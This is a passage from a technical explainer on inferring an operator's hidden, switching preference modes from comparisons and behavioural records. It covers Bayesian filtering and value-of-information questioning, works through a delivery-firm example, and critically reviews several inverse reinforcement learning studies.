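|---|---|---|
| Economy, economy | 0.40 × 0.12 × 0.96 × 0.12 | 0.6% |
| Economy, speed | 0.40 × 0.12 × 0.04 × 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Speed, economy | 0.60 × 0.88 × 0.23 × 0.12 | 1.5% |
| Speed, speed | 0.60 × 0.88 × 0.77 × 0.88 | 35.8% |

The total is about 38%, compared with 25% for an indifferent firm. If the engineers had at first thought these two explanations equally likely, the answers would raise the probability of the two-mode explanation to 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.25), or about 60%.

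Basu and colleagues apply the same rule to all the candidate weights at once:

$$p(w,\beta \mid a_1,a_2) \propto P(a_1,a_2 \mid w,\beta)\; p(w,\beta)$$

The learner starts by treating all permitted weights as equally likely. Bıyık limits the length of each weight vector to at most 1, which prevents the learner from fitting consistent answers with ever larger weights. Once the operator's answers are included, the distribution has no simple formula, so the learner approximates it with a large sample of candidate models. It draws the sample with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which repeatedly proposes a small change to a candidate and tends to keep changes that make the recorded answers more probable.

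The experiments use a simpler version with a uniform transition prior, which splits the sum into two factors, one for each answer. A hierarchical query then gives the same information as two single comparisons, each with a known experience before it. This version doesn't use the persistence that separated 39.5% from 25%. It identifies the modes because some experiences make one of them more likely. If the firm were in speed mode after 90% of bad weeks and 10% of good ones, it would pick A 20% of the time after bad weeks and 80% after good ones, while an indifferent firm would pick A 50% of the time after both. For an operator whose modes last for months, a prior that favours staying in the same mode would let the learner use persistence as well.

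Basu and colleagues show in simulation, but do not prove, that their queries can recover two rewards. They leave guarantees for other numbers of modes and comparisons to later research. Bıyık notes that knowing the form of the transitions may not make the problem easier, because the transition weights are extra unknowns. The thesis also allows more than two clips in each comparison. Given the theorem about triples, these larger comparisons could supply information that pairs lack, but the experiments used only pairs.

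### Stopping the modes from swapping labels

The numbering of the modes is arbitrary. If engineers swap the reward weights of modes 1 and 2, and swap the transition weights as well, every answer keeps the same probability, so every good candidate model has a relabelled version that fits equally well. Statisticians call this *label switching*.

The learner gets misleading results if it averages candidates that number the modes differently. If half of them label economy as mode 1 and the other half label it as mode 2, the average score for each schedule in each mode is (3 + 1) / 2 = 2, and the firm appears indifferent between the schedules in both modes. Four modes can be labelled in 24 equivalent ways.

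Basu and colleagues remove the duplicates with an ordering rule. They number the modes in decreasing order of the first transition weight and discard any candidate that breaks the order. The rule works best if the first feature clearly affects which mode comes next. For the delivery firm, the engineers could put the share of late deliveries first, so that mode 1 is always the mode that late deliveries make more likely. A feature with nearly equal weights in both modes would be a poor choice, because small errors in the estimates could reverse the order.

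### Choosing the next question

People tire of answering questions, so Basu and colleagues have the computer select each query from a database. After an answer, every candidate model loses weight according to how improbable that model considered the answer. The total loss is the *volume removed*, and the computer picks the query with the largest expected loss. Given M sampled candidates, it minimizes

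$$\sum_{(a_1,a_2)} \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{s=1}^{M} P(a_1,a_2 \mid w_s,\beta_s)\right)^2$$

Two comparisons have four possible answer patterns. If one pattern is certain, the sum is 1 and the query removes no volume. If the average prediction gives each pattern a probability of 25%, the sum reaches its minimum of 0.25 and the expected volume removed reaches its maximum of 0.75.

But Bıyık proves that a query whose options are all identical also achieves the maximum volume removal score. Every candidate gives 50–50 odds for two identical clips, so the answer doesn't help identify the right candidate. A question is much better when half the candidates are almost sure that the driver will pick the left clip and the rest are almost sure of the right, because either answer eliminates half of them. Volume removal scores these two questions equally because the candidates' combined prediction is even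 in both cases. Hierarchical queries have the same problem, since four identical clips also give each answer pattern a 25% probability.

A database of randomly generated queries may well contain nearly identical clips, which people find hard to compare, though exactly identical ones are unlikely. In the thesis's ranking simulations, choosing queries by volume removal did worse than choosing them at random. Bıyık instead recommends *mutual information*, which measures how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights and is zero for identical clips. The thesis also suggests mutual information for hierarchical queries, but for these it reports only the original experiments, which used volume removal.

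### Simulated drivers

Basu and colleagues first tested the method on simulated drivers with known weights. They measured success by the cosine of the angle between the true and estimated weights. A value of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

The first simulated drivers always chose the option, and moved to the mode, that their weights made more probable. With random feature values in place of driving clips, the estimates came close to the true weights for all five drivers on average, even though the computer chose queries at random. The researchers then switched to driving, with five features, two modes and a database of 10,000 randomly generated hierarchical queries. Active selection sped up learning compared with random selection, but the improvement was clear for only one of the two mode rewards.

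The researchers next simulated five noisy drivers, who chose with softmax probabilities. The method still recovered both mode rewards and the transition weights, though the weights took longest. These simulations ran for up to 2,000 queries, or 4,000 answers. A person who answered one comparison every ten seconds would need about eleven hours to give that many answers.

Transition weights are slow to learn because they affect answers only by changing the chance of each mode, and the learner never sees the mode. They are harder to learn when the modes are similar. If an event raises the delivery firm's chance of being in speed mode from 50% to 60%, its chance of picking B rises by 7.6 percentage points. If both modes instead favoured B, by gaps of 2 and 1.8, the same event would change the chance of picking B by only 0.2 points, and detecting that change would take about 500 times as many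 answers. If the modes were identical, no number of answers would reveal the transitions.

Basu and colleagues also varied how much time the simulated drivers spent in each mode. The method learned both rewards, but it learned a mode's reward faster when the driver was in that mode more often. Their calculation assumed equal starting odds for the modes even when this was wrong, so the method seems to tolerate some error in the prior. An operator's rare modes will still be learned least well, and for the delivery firm that could be the mode it enters in a crisis.

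These results show that the procedure can recover weights when the drivers behave exactly as the model assumes and the model has the right features, number of modes and transition formula. The cosine measure also ignores the length of the weight vector. A transition estimate with the right direction but half the right length scores a perfect 1, yet it would put the chance of a mode at 73% where the true figure was 88%.

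### Ten real drivers

In a study with ten people, Basu and colleagues first learned a general model from 50 hierarchical queries, then used it as the starting point for learning each participant's weights. They then showed each participant a context clip followed by five continuations. Two were the best manoeuvres under the participant's two learned rewards, two came from altered versions of those rewards, and one came from a random reward. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I would like to ride this car" for each continuation on a seven-point scale.

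Participants rated the manoeuvres from the learned rewards highest and those from the random reward lowest, and the advantage of the learned rewards was statistically significant. So the method learned something about how these people like to be driven. Most of what it learned was common to all participants, who wanted the car to go fast and keep clear of other cars. They differed more over how closely it should follow the lane and how near it could come to the edge of the road.

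The evidence for modes was much weaker. Each participant's two rewards gave average scores only 6% to 12% apart. Participants sometimes preferred the manoeuvre from one reward and sometimes the other, but their ratings did not vary significantly with the mode they were supposed to be in. In his thesis, Bıyık calls the results "inconclusive" on whether some people change their preferences in response to other drivers. He also softens the original claim that changing rewards match human preferences better than a fixed one, writing only that they "may".

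Basu and colleagues attribute the small difference partly to the unrealistic simulation and partly to having few queries left to distinguish modes. Only a tiny part of the space of possible rewards produces legal driving, and most of the queries were used to find it. Starting every participant from the same general model may also have kept the estimates close together. The results don't show whether the method missed real modes or the participants had none.

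It also leaves open whether a second reward is useful. None of the five manoeuvres came from a single reward fitted to the same participant's answers, so the high ratings could reflect good learning of one stable preference. A fairer test would be to fit one-reward and two-reward models to the same participants' answers and compare how well each predicts their new choices after calm and provoking clips. If the second reward improved predictions mainly after the provoking clips, that would be evidence that events on the road had changed what participants wanted.

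## Learning modes from records of behaviour

An operator may have little time to make comparisons but have years of records. The delivery firm's files might show which schedule it ran each week, when it hired drivers and how many deliveries arrived late. *Inverse reinforcement learning* estimates a reward function from such records by finding one that would make the recorded actions likely. Much of the work on versions with several modes comes from research on animals, which cannot tell researchers what they prefer.

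### From actions to rewards

An action can be valuable for what it makes possible later. A firm that leases extra vans in October may want faster deliveries now, or it may be preparing for December. The methods below therefore apply the softmax choice rule to an action's long-run value, Q, instead of its immediate reward:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)}} \qquad\qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

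Here s is the present situation, a is the action, r is the immediate reward, and V(s′) is the long-run value of the next situation, s′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. To average over s′, the analyst needs a model of the environment, which gives the probability of each next situation after each action.

Even a perfect record of behaviour leaves the reward uncertain. Someone who walks from A to B may like B or dislike A, as Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, point out. They build on an earlier result that describes the ambiguity exactly. If π is the probability of each action at time t, and ν is any table of made-up values for each situation and date (with zeros at the end of the record), then the reward

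$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a \mid s) + \nu_t(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\nu_{t+1}(s')]$$

predicts exactly the same behaviour. The analyst can choose ν freely at every date, so a reward that may change over time is even harder to pin down than a fixed one.

Assuming a single fixed reward removes some of this freedom but, as with comparisons, mixes together the goals of anyone who switches between them. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) simulated a traveller on a five-by-five grid who set out for the far corner but sometimes gave up and turned back, often after running into an obstacle. The single reward they fitted to these journeys was a mixture of the two goals, closer to that of reaching the far corner.

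### Expectation-maximisation

If the analyst knew which mode produced each action, fitting the rewards would be straightforward, and if the rewards were known, it would be easy to estimate the modes. *Expectation-maximisation* starts with neither and alternates between them:

1. Start with a rough guess at each mode's reward.
2. For every action in the record, calculate the probability that each mode produced it.
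3. Refit each mode's reward, counting each action in proportion to that mode's probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Suppose the delivery firm's records cover four months, with four weekly choices in each, and that the firm stayed in one mode throughout each month. It chose AAAA in the first month, AAAB in the second, ABBB in the third and BBBB in the fourth. The analyst guesses that the firm picks A 60% of the time in mode 1 and 40% in mode 2, and that the modes are equally common. Under these guesses, the second month's choices have a probability of 0.6³ × 0.4 = 0.086 in mode 1 and 0.4³ × 0.6 = 0.038 in mode 2, so the probability that the firm was in mode 1 that month is 69%.

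| Round | Mode 1's share of AAAB | Mode 1's share of ABBB | Refitted chance of A in mode 1 | Refitted chance of A in mode 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 31% | 72% | 28% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% | 83% | 17% |
| 3 | 96% | 4% | 86% | 14% |
| Final | 98% | 2% | 87% | 13% |

The final figures correspond to a reward gap of about 1.9 in each direction, close to the gap of 2 in the firm's economy and speed modes. But if the analyst had started both modes at 50%, the procedure would have split every month evenly between them and the estimates would never have changed. The procedure can also settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so analysts usually try several starting points.

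Early methods for several rewards also assumed one mode per record. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) keeps that assumption but infers the number of modes from the data. Before accounting for a record's actions, the method gives each existing mode a probability proportional to the number of other records in it, and reserves a small probability for a new mode. If 12 of the firm's other records are in economy mode and 7 are in speed mode, and the analyst gives a new mode the weight of one record, the probabilities for a twentieth record start at 60%, 35% and 5%. The method can't represent a firm that switches modes partway through a record.

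### Three ways to model a switch within a record

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (2022), let the reward change smoothly. Their method, DIRL, blends several reward maps u, each of which scores every location:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_k \alpha_{k,t}\, u_k(s) \qquad\qquad \alpha_{k,t} = \alpha_{k,t-1} + \text{a small random change}$$

For thirsty mice in a maze with 127 nodes, one of which had a water port, the method found a water map and a home map. The weight on the water map started high when a mouse entered the maze, then fell. After about six seconds, home became more rewarding than the water port.

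DIRL gives each map the same weight at the same moment in every record. Ashwood and colleagues therefore first had to select runs that followed a similar course, and they say the method needs more than a hundred such runs. To use DIRL, the delivery firm would have to supply over a hundred comparable seasons in which its priorities changed around the same week.

Zhu and colleagues replace the gradual blend with abrupt switches. Their method, HIQL, uses a Markov chain in which the chance of a switch depends only on the present mode, as in a switching utility model with equal transition utilities. But HIQL estimates the transition matrix from the records, while Basu and colleagues write theirs by hand. Its expectation step works through each record forwards and backwards, so a later action can help to identify an earlier mode.

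HIQL predicted the mice's moves better than DIRL, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that a step function probably describes changes of goal better than a smooth curve. The comparison doesn't isolate that difference, because HIQL also did better on the simulated grid when both methods had only one reward. Some of its advantage therefore came from the way it fits rewards. Zhu and colleagues did let DIRL's weights change faster to test whether it could then imitate abrupt switches, but this made little difference.

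Another of their experiments suggests that a change of mode may not mean a change of objective. Nine mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the researchers moved the water to the other spout once a mouse was choosing well. HIQL found three modes: exploiting the current spout, responding at random after errors, and deliberately trying the other spout. The mice chose correctly 86% of the time in the first mode, 64% in the second and 56% in the third, but they may have wanted water just as much in all three. Similarly, if the firm tried schedule B for a few weeks to see how it performed, the method could record a new mode even though the firm's objectives had not changed.

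*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SWIRL, a method in which the chance of a switch also depends on where the animal is. For example, a mouse that has reached the water can become more likely to change goal. SWIRL is close to a switching utility model but more flexible in one respect, because it can learn a different effect of location for each current mode, which transition utilities cannot express.

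SWIRL also lets a mode's reward depend on the last few locations. The maze's port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so staying there after a drink had little benefit. With a window of two locations, the fitted reward in one mode was 1.0 for leaving the port and 0.4 for staying. In a simulation with a similar rule, only the version of SWIRL with both location-dependent switches and a two-location window recovered the true rewards accurately.

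The analyst has to choose the length of the window. Windows of three and four locations predicted the mice's moves even better, although they divided the records into modes in much the same way. In a second set of records, which listed actions such as grooming and sniffing, a longer window made predictions worse. Long windows also take more computation. Two locations in a 127-node maze have 16,129 possible combinations and four have about 260 million, though a mouse can't produce most of them.

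### PRISM and the recurrent network

Sheng and colleagues' method, PRISM (May 2026), uses a recurrent neural network, which processes a record one step at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier steps, so they don't have to choose a window. The table compares PRISM with the other three methods.

| Method | How the reward changes | What the chance of a change depends on |
|---|---|---|
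| DIRL | Gradually, as the blend of maps shifts | Nothing in the model, as the weights drift at random |
| HIQL | Abruptly, between modes | The present mode |
| SWIRL | Abruptly, between modes | The present mode and situation |
| PRISM | Through mode probabilities at each step | A learned summary of the record so far |

At step i, the network gives each mode k a weight f. PRISM then multiplies the weight by the probability π of the recorded action under that mode's reward, and divides by the total for all modes:

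$$P(\text{mode } k \text{ at step } i) = \frac{f_k(i)\; \pi_k(a_i \mid s_i)}{\sum_j f_j(i)\; \pi_j(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

Suppose the network gives the delivery firm a weight of 0.7 for economy and 0.3 for speed, and the firm picks B. Economy scores 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.084 and speed scores 0.3 × 0.88 = 0.264, so the probability that the firm was in speed mode is 0.264 / 0.348, or 76%. When PRISM refits the rewards, that week counts as 0.76 of an observation for speed and 0.24 for economy. PRISM also adjusts the network so that its weights are closer to these probabilities, then begins the next round.

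Sheng and colleagues prove that this refitting separates exactly into one problem for the network and one for each reward. Each reward can then be solved for directly. The drawback is that, once the network has set its weights, the formula treats every step separately. If the firm's choice in one week is ambiguous and it picks B for the next ten, HIQL uses those later choices to revise its estimate for the ambiguous week, but PRISM's formula does not.

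The first test of PRISM used a simulated traveller whose probability of switching goals depended on c, a hidden count of the obstacles it had met. The probability was min(0.15c, 0.9), which is 15% after one obstacle, 45% after three and 90% from the sixth onwards. The count returned to zero after a switch. A Markov chain based only on the current goal must use the same switching probability however many obstacles the traveller has met. PRISM predicted held-out journeys best, and in the plotted example its estimate of the mode followed the hidden count.

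Its advantage in recovering the rewards was less clear. The table gives the error in the value of each goal's learned behaviour.

| Method | Error for the original goal | Error for giving up |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| HIQL | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| One fixed reward | 2.06 | 6.74 |

Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM had the lowest error for both goals, but in their figures the single reward had a lower error on the original goal. PRISM also beat HIQL on that goal by less than the reported spread of its results. The benefit of a second mode was in recovering the goal that the single reward represented worst.

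The test with real animals used ten thirsty mice that had explored the maze for seven hours. The researchers divided the mice's movements into 238 records of 500 steps. PRISM's water, home and exploring modes were much like SWIRL's, but PRISM predicted held-out records better, with a log-likelihood of −0.65 against SWIRL's −0.73. If these are averages per move in natural logarithms, as their size suggests, PRISM gave a typical move a probability of about 52%, and SWIRL about 48%.

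That margin is hard to interpret for two reasons. The comparison used SWIRL's two-location window, although Ke and colleagues had found that longer windows fitted better. PRISM's network also receives the action at each step as input, so the model may be predicting that action partly from the action itself. Suppose the delivery firm chose its schedule by tossing a coin. A network given the result could assign every A to economy and every B to speed, and the model would then give each choice a probability of 88%. A model given only earlier weeks could not exceed 50% on average.

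Sheng and colleagues mention a variant that would avoid this problem by predicting the mode from the previous mode and observation. They report that it fitted about as well in preliminary tests, which is somewhat reassuring, but they give no figures. Its reward maps were also harder to interpret.

The same problem could affect the number of modes, because a network that is given each action can use extra modes to match it more closely. In the maze, the gains from extra modes shrank, but the log-likelihood still rose from −0.65 with three modes to −0.59 with four and −0.52 with six.

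They also applied PRISM to recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. They grouped the camera images into 2,048 types of situation and the movements into 32 types of action. With four modes, PRISM distinguished between approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and making small adjustments. Here too the fit kept improving up to six modes, the most they tried, but the extra modes lasted too briefly to interpret.

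The method found these phases without labels, and their boundaries were consistent across objects and settings. But a person who grasps a cup and then carries it probably has the same objective throughout, which is to move the cup. For the delivery firm, the equivalent phases would be loading, driving and unloading, and it would be a mistake for a dispatch system to treat them as changes in what the firm wanted.

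### Looking for the fewest switches

Shehab and colleagues instead handle the ambiguity by looking for a reward sequence that explains the behaviour with as few changes as possible. Their algorithm starts at the end of the record and finds the longest final stretch that one constant reward can explain. It marks a switch where that stretch begins, then repeats this on the earlier part of the record.

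This procedure provably finds the smallest possible number of switches, and its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof assumes that the analyst knows the environment and the exact probability of every action in every situation at every date. The operator may have switched more often than this minimum. The method doesn't look for modes that recur, so it could fit two unrelated rewards to two economy periods. It also doesn't model what causes a switch.

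When recorded actions are the analyst's only data, the method allows a margin of error around each estimated probability. Shehab and colleagues tested this on a five-by-five grid with 50 time steps and five true switches, using ten sets of random rewards.

| Number of recorded journeys | Average number of switches found |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

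With less data the margins are wider, so an explanation with fewer switches can fit within them. The method therefore missed switches but never reported false ones, which is useful if a false alarm would be harmful. But all the journeys in a test had the same switching dates. The delivery firm has only one record of each week, so it could never supply even two journeys with the same switching dates, let alone eight million.

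### From mice to operators

The mouse studies are good evidence that these methods can find distinct goals in unlabelled behaviour, at least when the goals are in different places and the animal returns to them often. An operator's records usually contain far fewer decisions. The maze data contain about 119,000 moves, and a firm that made one scheduling decision a week would need more than 2,000 years to match that. A firm that logged every dispatcher's decision could collect as many in months, but it would then be modelling its dispatchers, whose aims may differ from the firm's.

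Records also become less informative about the firm's objectives after deployment, because the dispatch system now chooses the schedules and new records mostly reflect the reward that engineers gave it. An analyst who fitted a model to these records would recover that outdated reward and wrongly conclude that the firm's objectives had not changed. The useful evidence would be in the firm's own actions, such as overriding a schedule or paying for extra drivers.

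PRISM also requires a known or estimated model of how actions lead to new situations. This is simple in a maze, where a left turn leads to the same place every time. But a firm's managers may have chosen schedule A because they wrongly expected almost no late deliveries. If the analyst's model correctly predicts that A makes a quarter of deliveries late, the fitted reward will make it look as if the firm didn't mind lateness. One version of HIQL learns from recorded outcomes without an explicit model, and Sheng and colleagues propose a similar extension to PRISM. The analyst would then not have to build a model, but the managers' mistake would still look like a preference.

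PRISM works on complete records, so it is better suited to reviewing last year's decisions than to tracking the firm's current mode. The analyst also chooses the number of modes and names them afterwards. None of these studies used the recovered rewards to act on behalf of the animal or person studied, so they don't test whether a system that did so would serve anyone better.

For the delivery firm, old records are probably most useful for suggesting modes that engineers can then check by asking. If the fit shows a speed mode after weeks of late deliveries, they can ask the firm hierarchical queries with such a week as the context. The firm should then prefer speed in its answers too if its objectives had changed, but answer as it did before if it had only been trying out schedule B.

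## Tracking a mode that the operator does not announce

Once a dispatch system has learned the firm's modes, it still has to infer which one the firm is in each week. Managers may not announce a change or even notice it themselves. The system therefore keeps a *belief over modes*, which is its current probability for each mode, and updates it as the weeks pass.

### Predicting and correcting

The usual method is a *Bayesian filter*, which has two steps. It first predicts the new mode from the old belief and the transition probabilities, then corrects the prediction using what the operator chose. If b(i) is the belief in mode i, x is the last period's experience and a is the latest choice, the steps are

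$$\bar b_t(j) = \sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\,P(i \to j \mid x_{t-1}) \qquad\qquad b_t(j) = \frac{\bar b_t(j)\,P(a_t \mid j)}{\sum_m \bar b_t(m)\,P(a_t \mid m)}$$

The transition formula and the choice rule that Basu and colleagues use for learning supply everything the filter needs.

Suppose the system assigns a probability of 1 to the delivery firm having been in economy mode, and then half of a week's deliveries arrive late. The prediction step gives speed mode a probability of 0.23. The firm then picks schedule B, which it does 88% of the time in speed mode and 12% of the time in economy mode. Multiplying each mode's probability by the chance of picking B gives 0.23 × 0.88 = 0.202 for speed and 0.77 × 0.12 = 0.092 for economy, so the probability of speed mode rises to 0.202 / 0.294, or 0.69. A second choice of B in the same week raises it to 0.94. The model doesn't run a prediction step between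 the two choices because it assumes that the mode lasts all week.

Only the firm's own fresh decisions count as evidence, not schedules that the system chose or earlier choices that a manager simply repeats.

The belief in speed weakens when no new choices arrive. The next prediction step lowers it from 0.94 to 0.73 if no deliveries are late that week, but only to 0.92 if half are late again.

How quickly the filter follows a switch depends on how likely the designer thinks switches are. In the table, the firm picks A for 20 weeks and then B every week after that. A quarter of deliveries are late throughout, so the transition utilities are equal and only the prior matters.

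| Assumed weekly chance of a switch | Belief in speed after one B | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 1% | 8% | 42% | 84% |
| 10% | 49% | 88% | 97% |
| 50% | 88% | 88% | 88% |

A filter that started at even odds and made no allowance for switches would need 20 choices of B to cancel the 20 choices of A. A filter that assumes a 50% chance of a switch ignores everything except the latest choice. The 10% setting reacts within two weeks, but it is also more prone to false alarms. A firm still in economy mode will pick B in both of two given consecutive weeks about 1.4% of the time, and the filter will then indicate a switch that has not happened.

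### Acting on an uncertain belief

When the system's belief in speed mode is b, B is expected to earn 4b − 2 points more than A in the coming week. If changing schedules carries no penalty, the system should run B whenever b is above 0.5. If a change loses the firm 1 point because drivers need new rotas, b has to exceed 0.75 before one week's expected gain outweighs the loss. The system would then keep A at 0.69 and change to B at 0.94. It could reasonably change at a lower belief if speed mode is likely to last for several weeks.

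*Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that helps a person assemble electrical connectors. The person lines up the pairs of parts in any order, and the robot pushes each pair together. The robot updates its estimate of where the person's hand is going 30 times a second. Its filter assumes a 99% chance that the person's intention stays the same from one update to the next, which implies that an intention lasts 3.3 seconds on average.

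The robot registers that the person is working on a pair of parts only after the probability of that intention has stayed above 80% for two seconds, and it treats the work as finished when the probability drops below 25%. A hand passing over parts on its way elsewhere rarely keeps the probability that high for that long. The gap between the two thresholds also keeps the robot from switching back and forth when the probability hovers around a single value.

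A mistake matters more when the robot moves towards the person to be guided by hand. Huang and colleagues require a probability above 90% for half a second before the robot starts this movement, and the robot keeps checking until the person touches it. If the hand is heading for one of the parts instead, the robot withdraws. Their first model of hand movement made the belief change too sharply because tiny prediction errors counted as strong evidence. They corrected this by increasing the size of the errors assumed in the model.

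### When to ask

The system can also ask the firm which mode it is in. *Value of Information*, a standard idea in decision theory, compares the best expected reward after an answer with the best expected reward now. If y is the answer and R(a) is the reward of action a, a question is worth

$$\mathbb{E}_y\!\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a) \mid y]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a)]$$

*Value of Information* (2026) applies this to AI agents that can ask their users questions. The agent picks the question with the highest value after subtracting a fixed penalty per question. If no question's value exceeds the penalty, the agent acts without asking.

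At a belief of 0.69 in speed mode, schedule B has an expected reward of 0.69 × 3 + 0.31 × 1 = 2.38. If the firm truthfully named its mode, the system could always choose the schedule with a reward of 3, which would raise the expected reward of the next decision by 0.62 points. At a belief of 0.94, the gain is only 0.11 points. The table compares this gain with the value of observing one more ordinary choice between A and B, which indicates the wrong mode 12% of the time.

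| Belief in speed | Value of a truthful answer | Value of one more choice between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 0.94 | 0.11 | 0 |

The last value is zero because another choice by the firm would not change the system's decision. Even if the firm picked A, the belief in speed would fall only from 0.94 to 0.69, and the system would still run B.

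These figures cover only one week, but an answer stays useful for as long as the mode is likely to last. With a 10% weekly chance of a switch and no other evidence, an answer at 0.69 is worth 0.62 points in the first week, 0.50 in the second and 0.40 in the third, for a total of about 3.1 over all weeks. In practice it would be worth less, because the firm's later choices would gradually reveal the mode anyway.

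The loss from asking a question is harder to estimate. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that several tasks often share one person's attention, so a question about one task leaves less time for the others. But an agent can keep working while it waits for a reply. For the firm, the loss might be 0.1 points in a quiet week and 2 points during a snowstorm. At a belief of 0.69, the system should ask in the first case but probably not in the second.

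Some evidence suggests that the calculation helps. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tested an assistant that estimates the value of each question in this way. The assistant completed tasks more successfully, and with fewer questions, than assistants that were prompted or trained to ask clarifying questions. It also did better than one that chose questions by how much they would reduce uncertainty, regardless of whether the answers would affect what it should do.

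### Noticing a changed goal in the kitchen

Sometimes a person can't easily answer questions, for example on a noisy building site. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, designed a robot that detects a change in a person's goal from their actions alone. They tested it in cooking, where recipes share many steps. Someone chopping vegetables could be making a salad or a stew, and may still use what they have chopped if they change recipe.

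The robot has a list of recipes and many possible ways of making each one. It keeps up to three subsets of the person's past actions that might still be relevant, and adds each new action to all of them. The robot assumes that the goal has not changed until none of the subsets fits a known recipe, and then it infers a switch.

It then selects the earlier actions that still matter by dropping those that appear in the fewest recipes first, until the remaining ones and the latest action all fit a single recipe. This keeps general steps, such as fetching yogurt, for longer than specific ones.

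After a switch, the robot also tries to make the person's next move informative. It looks three steps ahead and favours actions that would help with many of the recipes it is still considering. Nobody can repeat an action in this kitchen, so once the robot has done the steps that many recipes share, the person is left with more specific ones, which reveal the recipe.

Ghose and colleagues tested the method in simulation with 30 recipes. The simulated cook could start with any recipe and switch to any of the other 29, which gave 870 pairs. In one condition the cook never switched, in another it switched once and made no mistakes, and in a third it switched once and had a 10% chance of a mistake at each step. They compared the method mainly with a 2018 recursive Bayesian filter, which allows for changing goals in much the same way as the filter described above.

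When the cook switched recipes, the new method found the correct one sooner than the filter, made its last wrong guess earlier and was right more often, whether or not the cook made mistakes. When the cook never switched, both methods made their last wrong guess about halfway through.

The 2018 filter judged each recipe mainly by the latest action, and it waited for informative actions instead of encouraging them. The new method differed in both respects and also had an explicit test for switches, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most. It also doesn't show that Bayesian filters are bad at following a changing goal. Ghose and colleagues themselves note that having to wait is not a fundamental limitation of Bayesian inference.

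The physical test was much smaller. One of the researchers began making a berry smoothie with a real robot, then switched to a fruit parfait by putting yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The robot detected the change and fetched oatmeal, while the filter did not register it until the final step. The method also needs a complete list of goals, strict turn-taking and actions that nobody repeats, conditions that the researchers acknowledge may not hold outside the laboratory.

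Its test for a switch would need changing to work for the delivery firm. A recipe can rule out an action completely, but under the softmax choice rule, economy mode always gives B some probability. The dispatch system would therefore need a threshold for how improbable a run of choices must be before it counts as a switch. The statistical alarms used to detect stale rewards provide this kind of threshold.

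### Training an assistant to follow a hidden goal

Instead of building a filter, a designer could reward an assistant for helping and hope it learns to infer the goal. *ColorGrid* (2025) tests this in a simple computer game. A leader and a follower move around a 32-by-32 grid and collect blocks of three colours. One colour earns points for both players and the other two lose points. The leader always knows which colour is correct, but the follower has to infer it by watching the leader. The correct colour changes about once every 48 steps.

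The researchers trained followers with independent proximal policy optimisation, a standard method in which each player learns independently, using its own rewards. The followers' learned behaviour depended on how many points the correct colour earned.

| Points for the correct colour | Points for a wrong colour | Average for a random block | What the follower learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | +0.67 | To collect every block |
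| 2 | −1 | 0 | To collect the correct colour often, with some mistakes |
| 1 | −1 | −0.33 | To collect nothing |

In the first and last cases, the follower found a policy that did not require knowing the goal. A simple program that collected whatever colour the leader had last picked up did much better than every trained follower. That program is like a crude filter because it assumes that the goal usually stays the same and that the leader's latest choice reveals it.

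Hidden switching was not the only reason for the failure. The researchers varied the chance of a switch at each step from 0% to 75%, and the followers' scores hardly changed. If switching had been the main difficulty, followers should have done far better when the goal never changed. The researchers suggest that sparse rewards also made learning hard. They ran many experiments with few repetitions of each, so the results are better evidence that this training method can fail than of how often it does.

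### When choices do not reveal the mode

A filter can only distinguish between modes that predict different choices. Suppose the firm has two modes that both favour B, by gaps of 2 and 1.8. A choice of B would raise the filter's belief in the first mode only from 23.2% to 23.7%. This is harmless if the system only has to choose between A and B, since B is better in both modes, but it matters if the modes favour different options in another decision, such as whether to lease more vans.

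Modes often predict the same choices at first and different ones only later. Cars going around a roundabout, for example, follow the same curve until they turn off, so their early movements are little help in predicting which exit they will take. Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, compared several methods of predicting a destination from a partly completed journey. On recordings of real roundabouts, a neural network trained to predict the correct exit gave at least 92% probability to a wrong one at 48% of the moments tested. Their own method, which learns what journeys to each destination look like and compares these with the observed path, made the same error at 14% of moments. They attribute the network's overconfidence to its training, which rewards it for putting all the probability on one exit even when several are still possible.

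One remedy is to create a situation in which the modes predict different actions. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, score each situation by summing the differences in predicted next actions over every pair of goals. For the delivery firm, the choice between A and B would score 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 on one such measure. A choice between two equally cheap and fast schedules would score zero.

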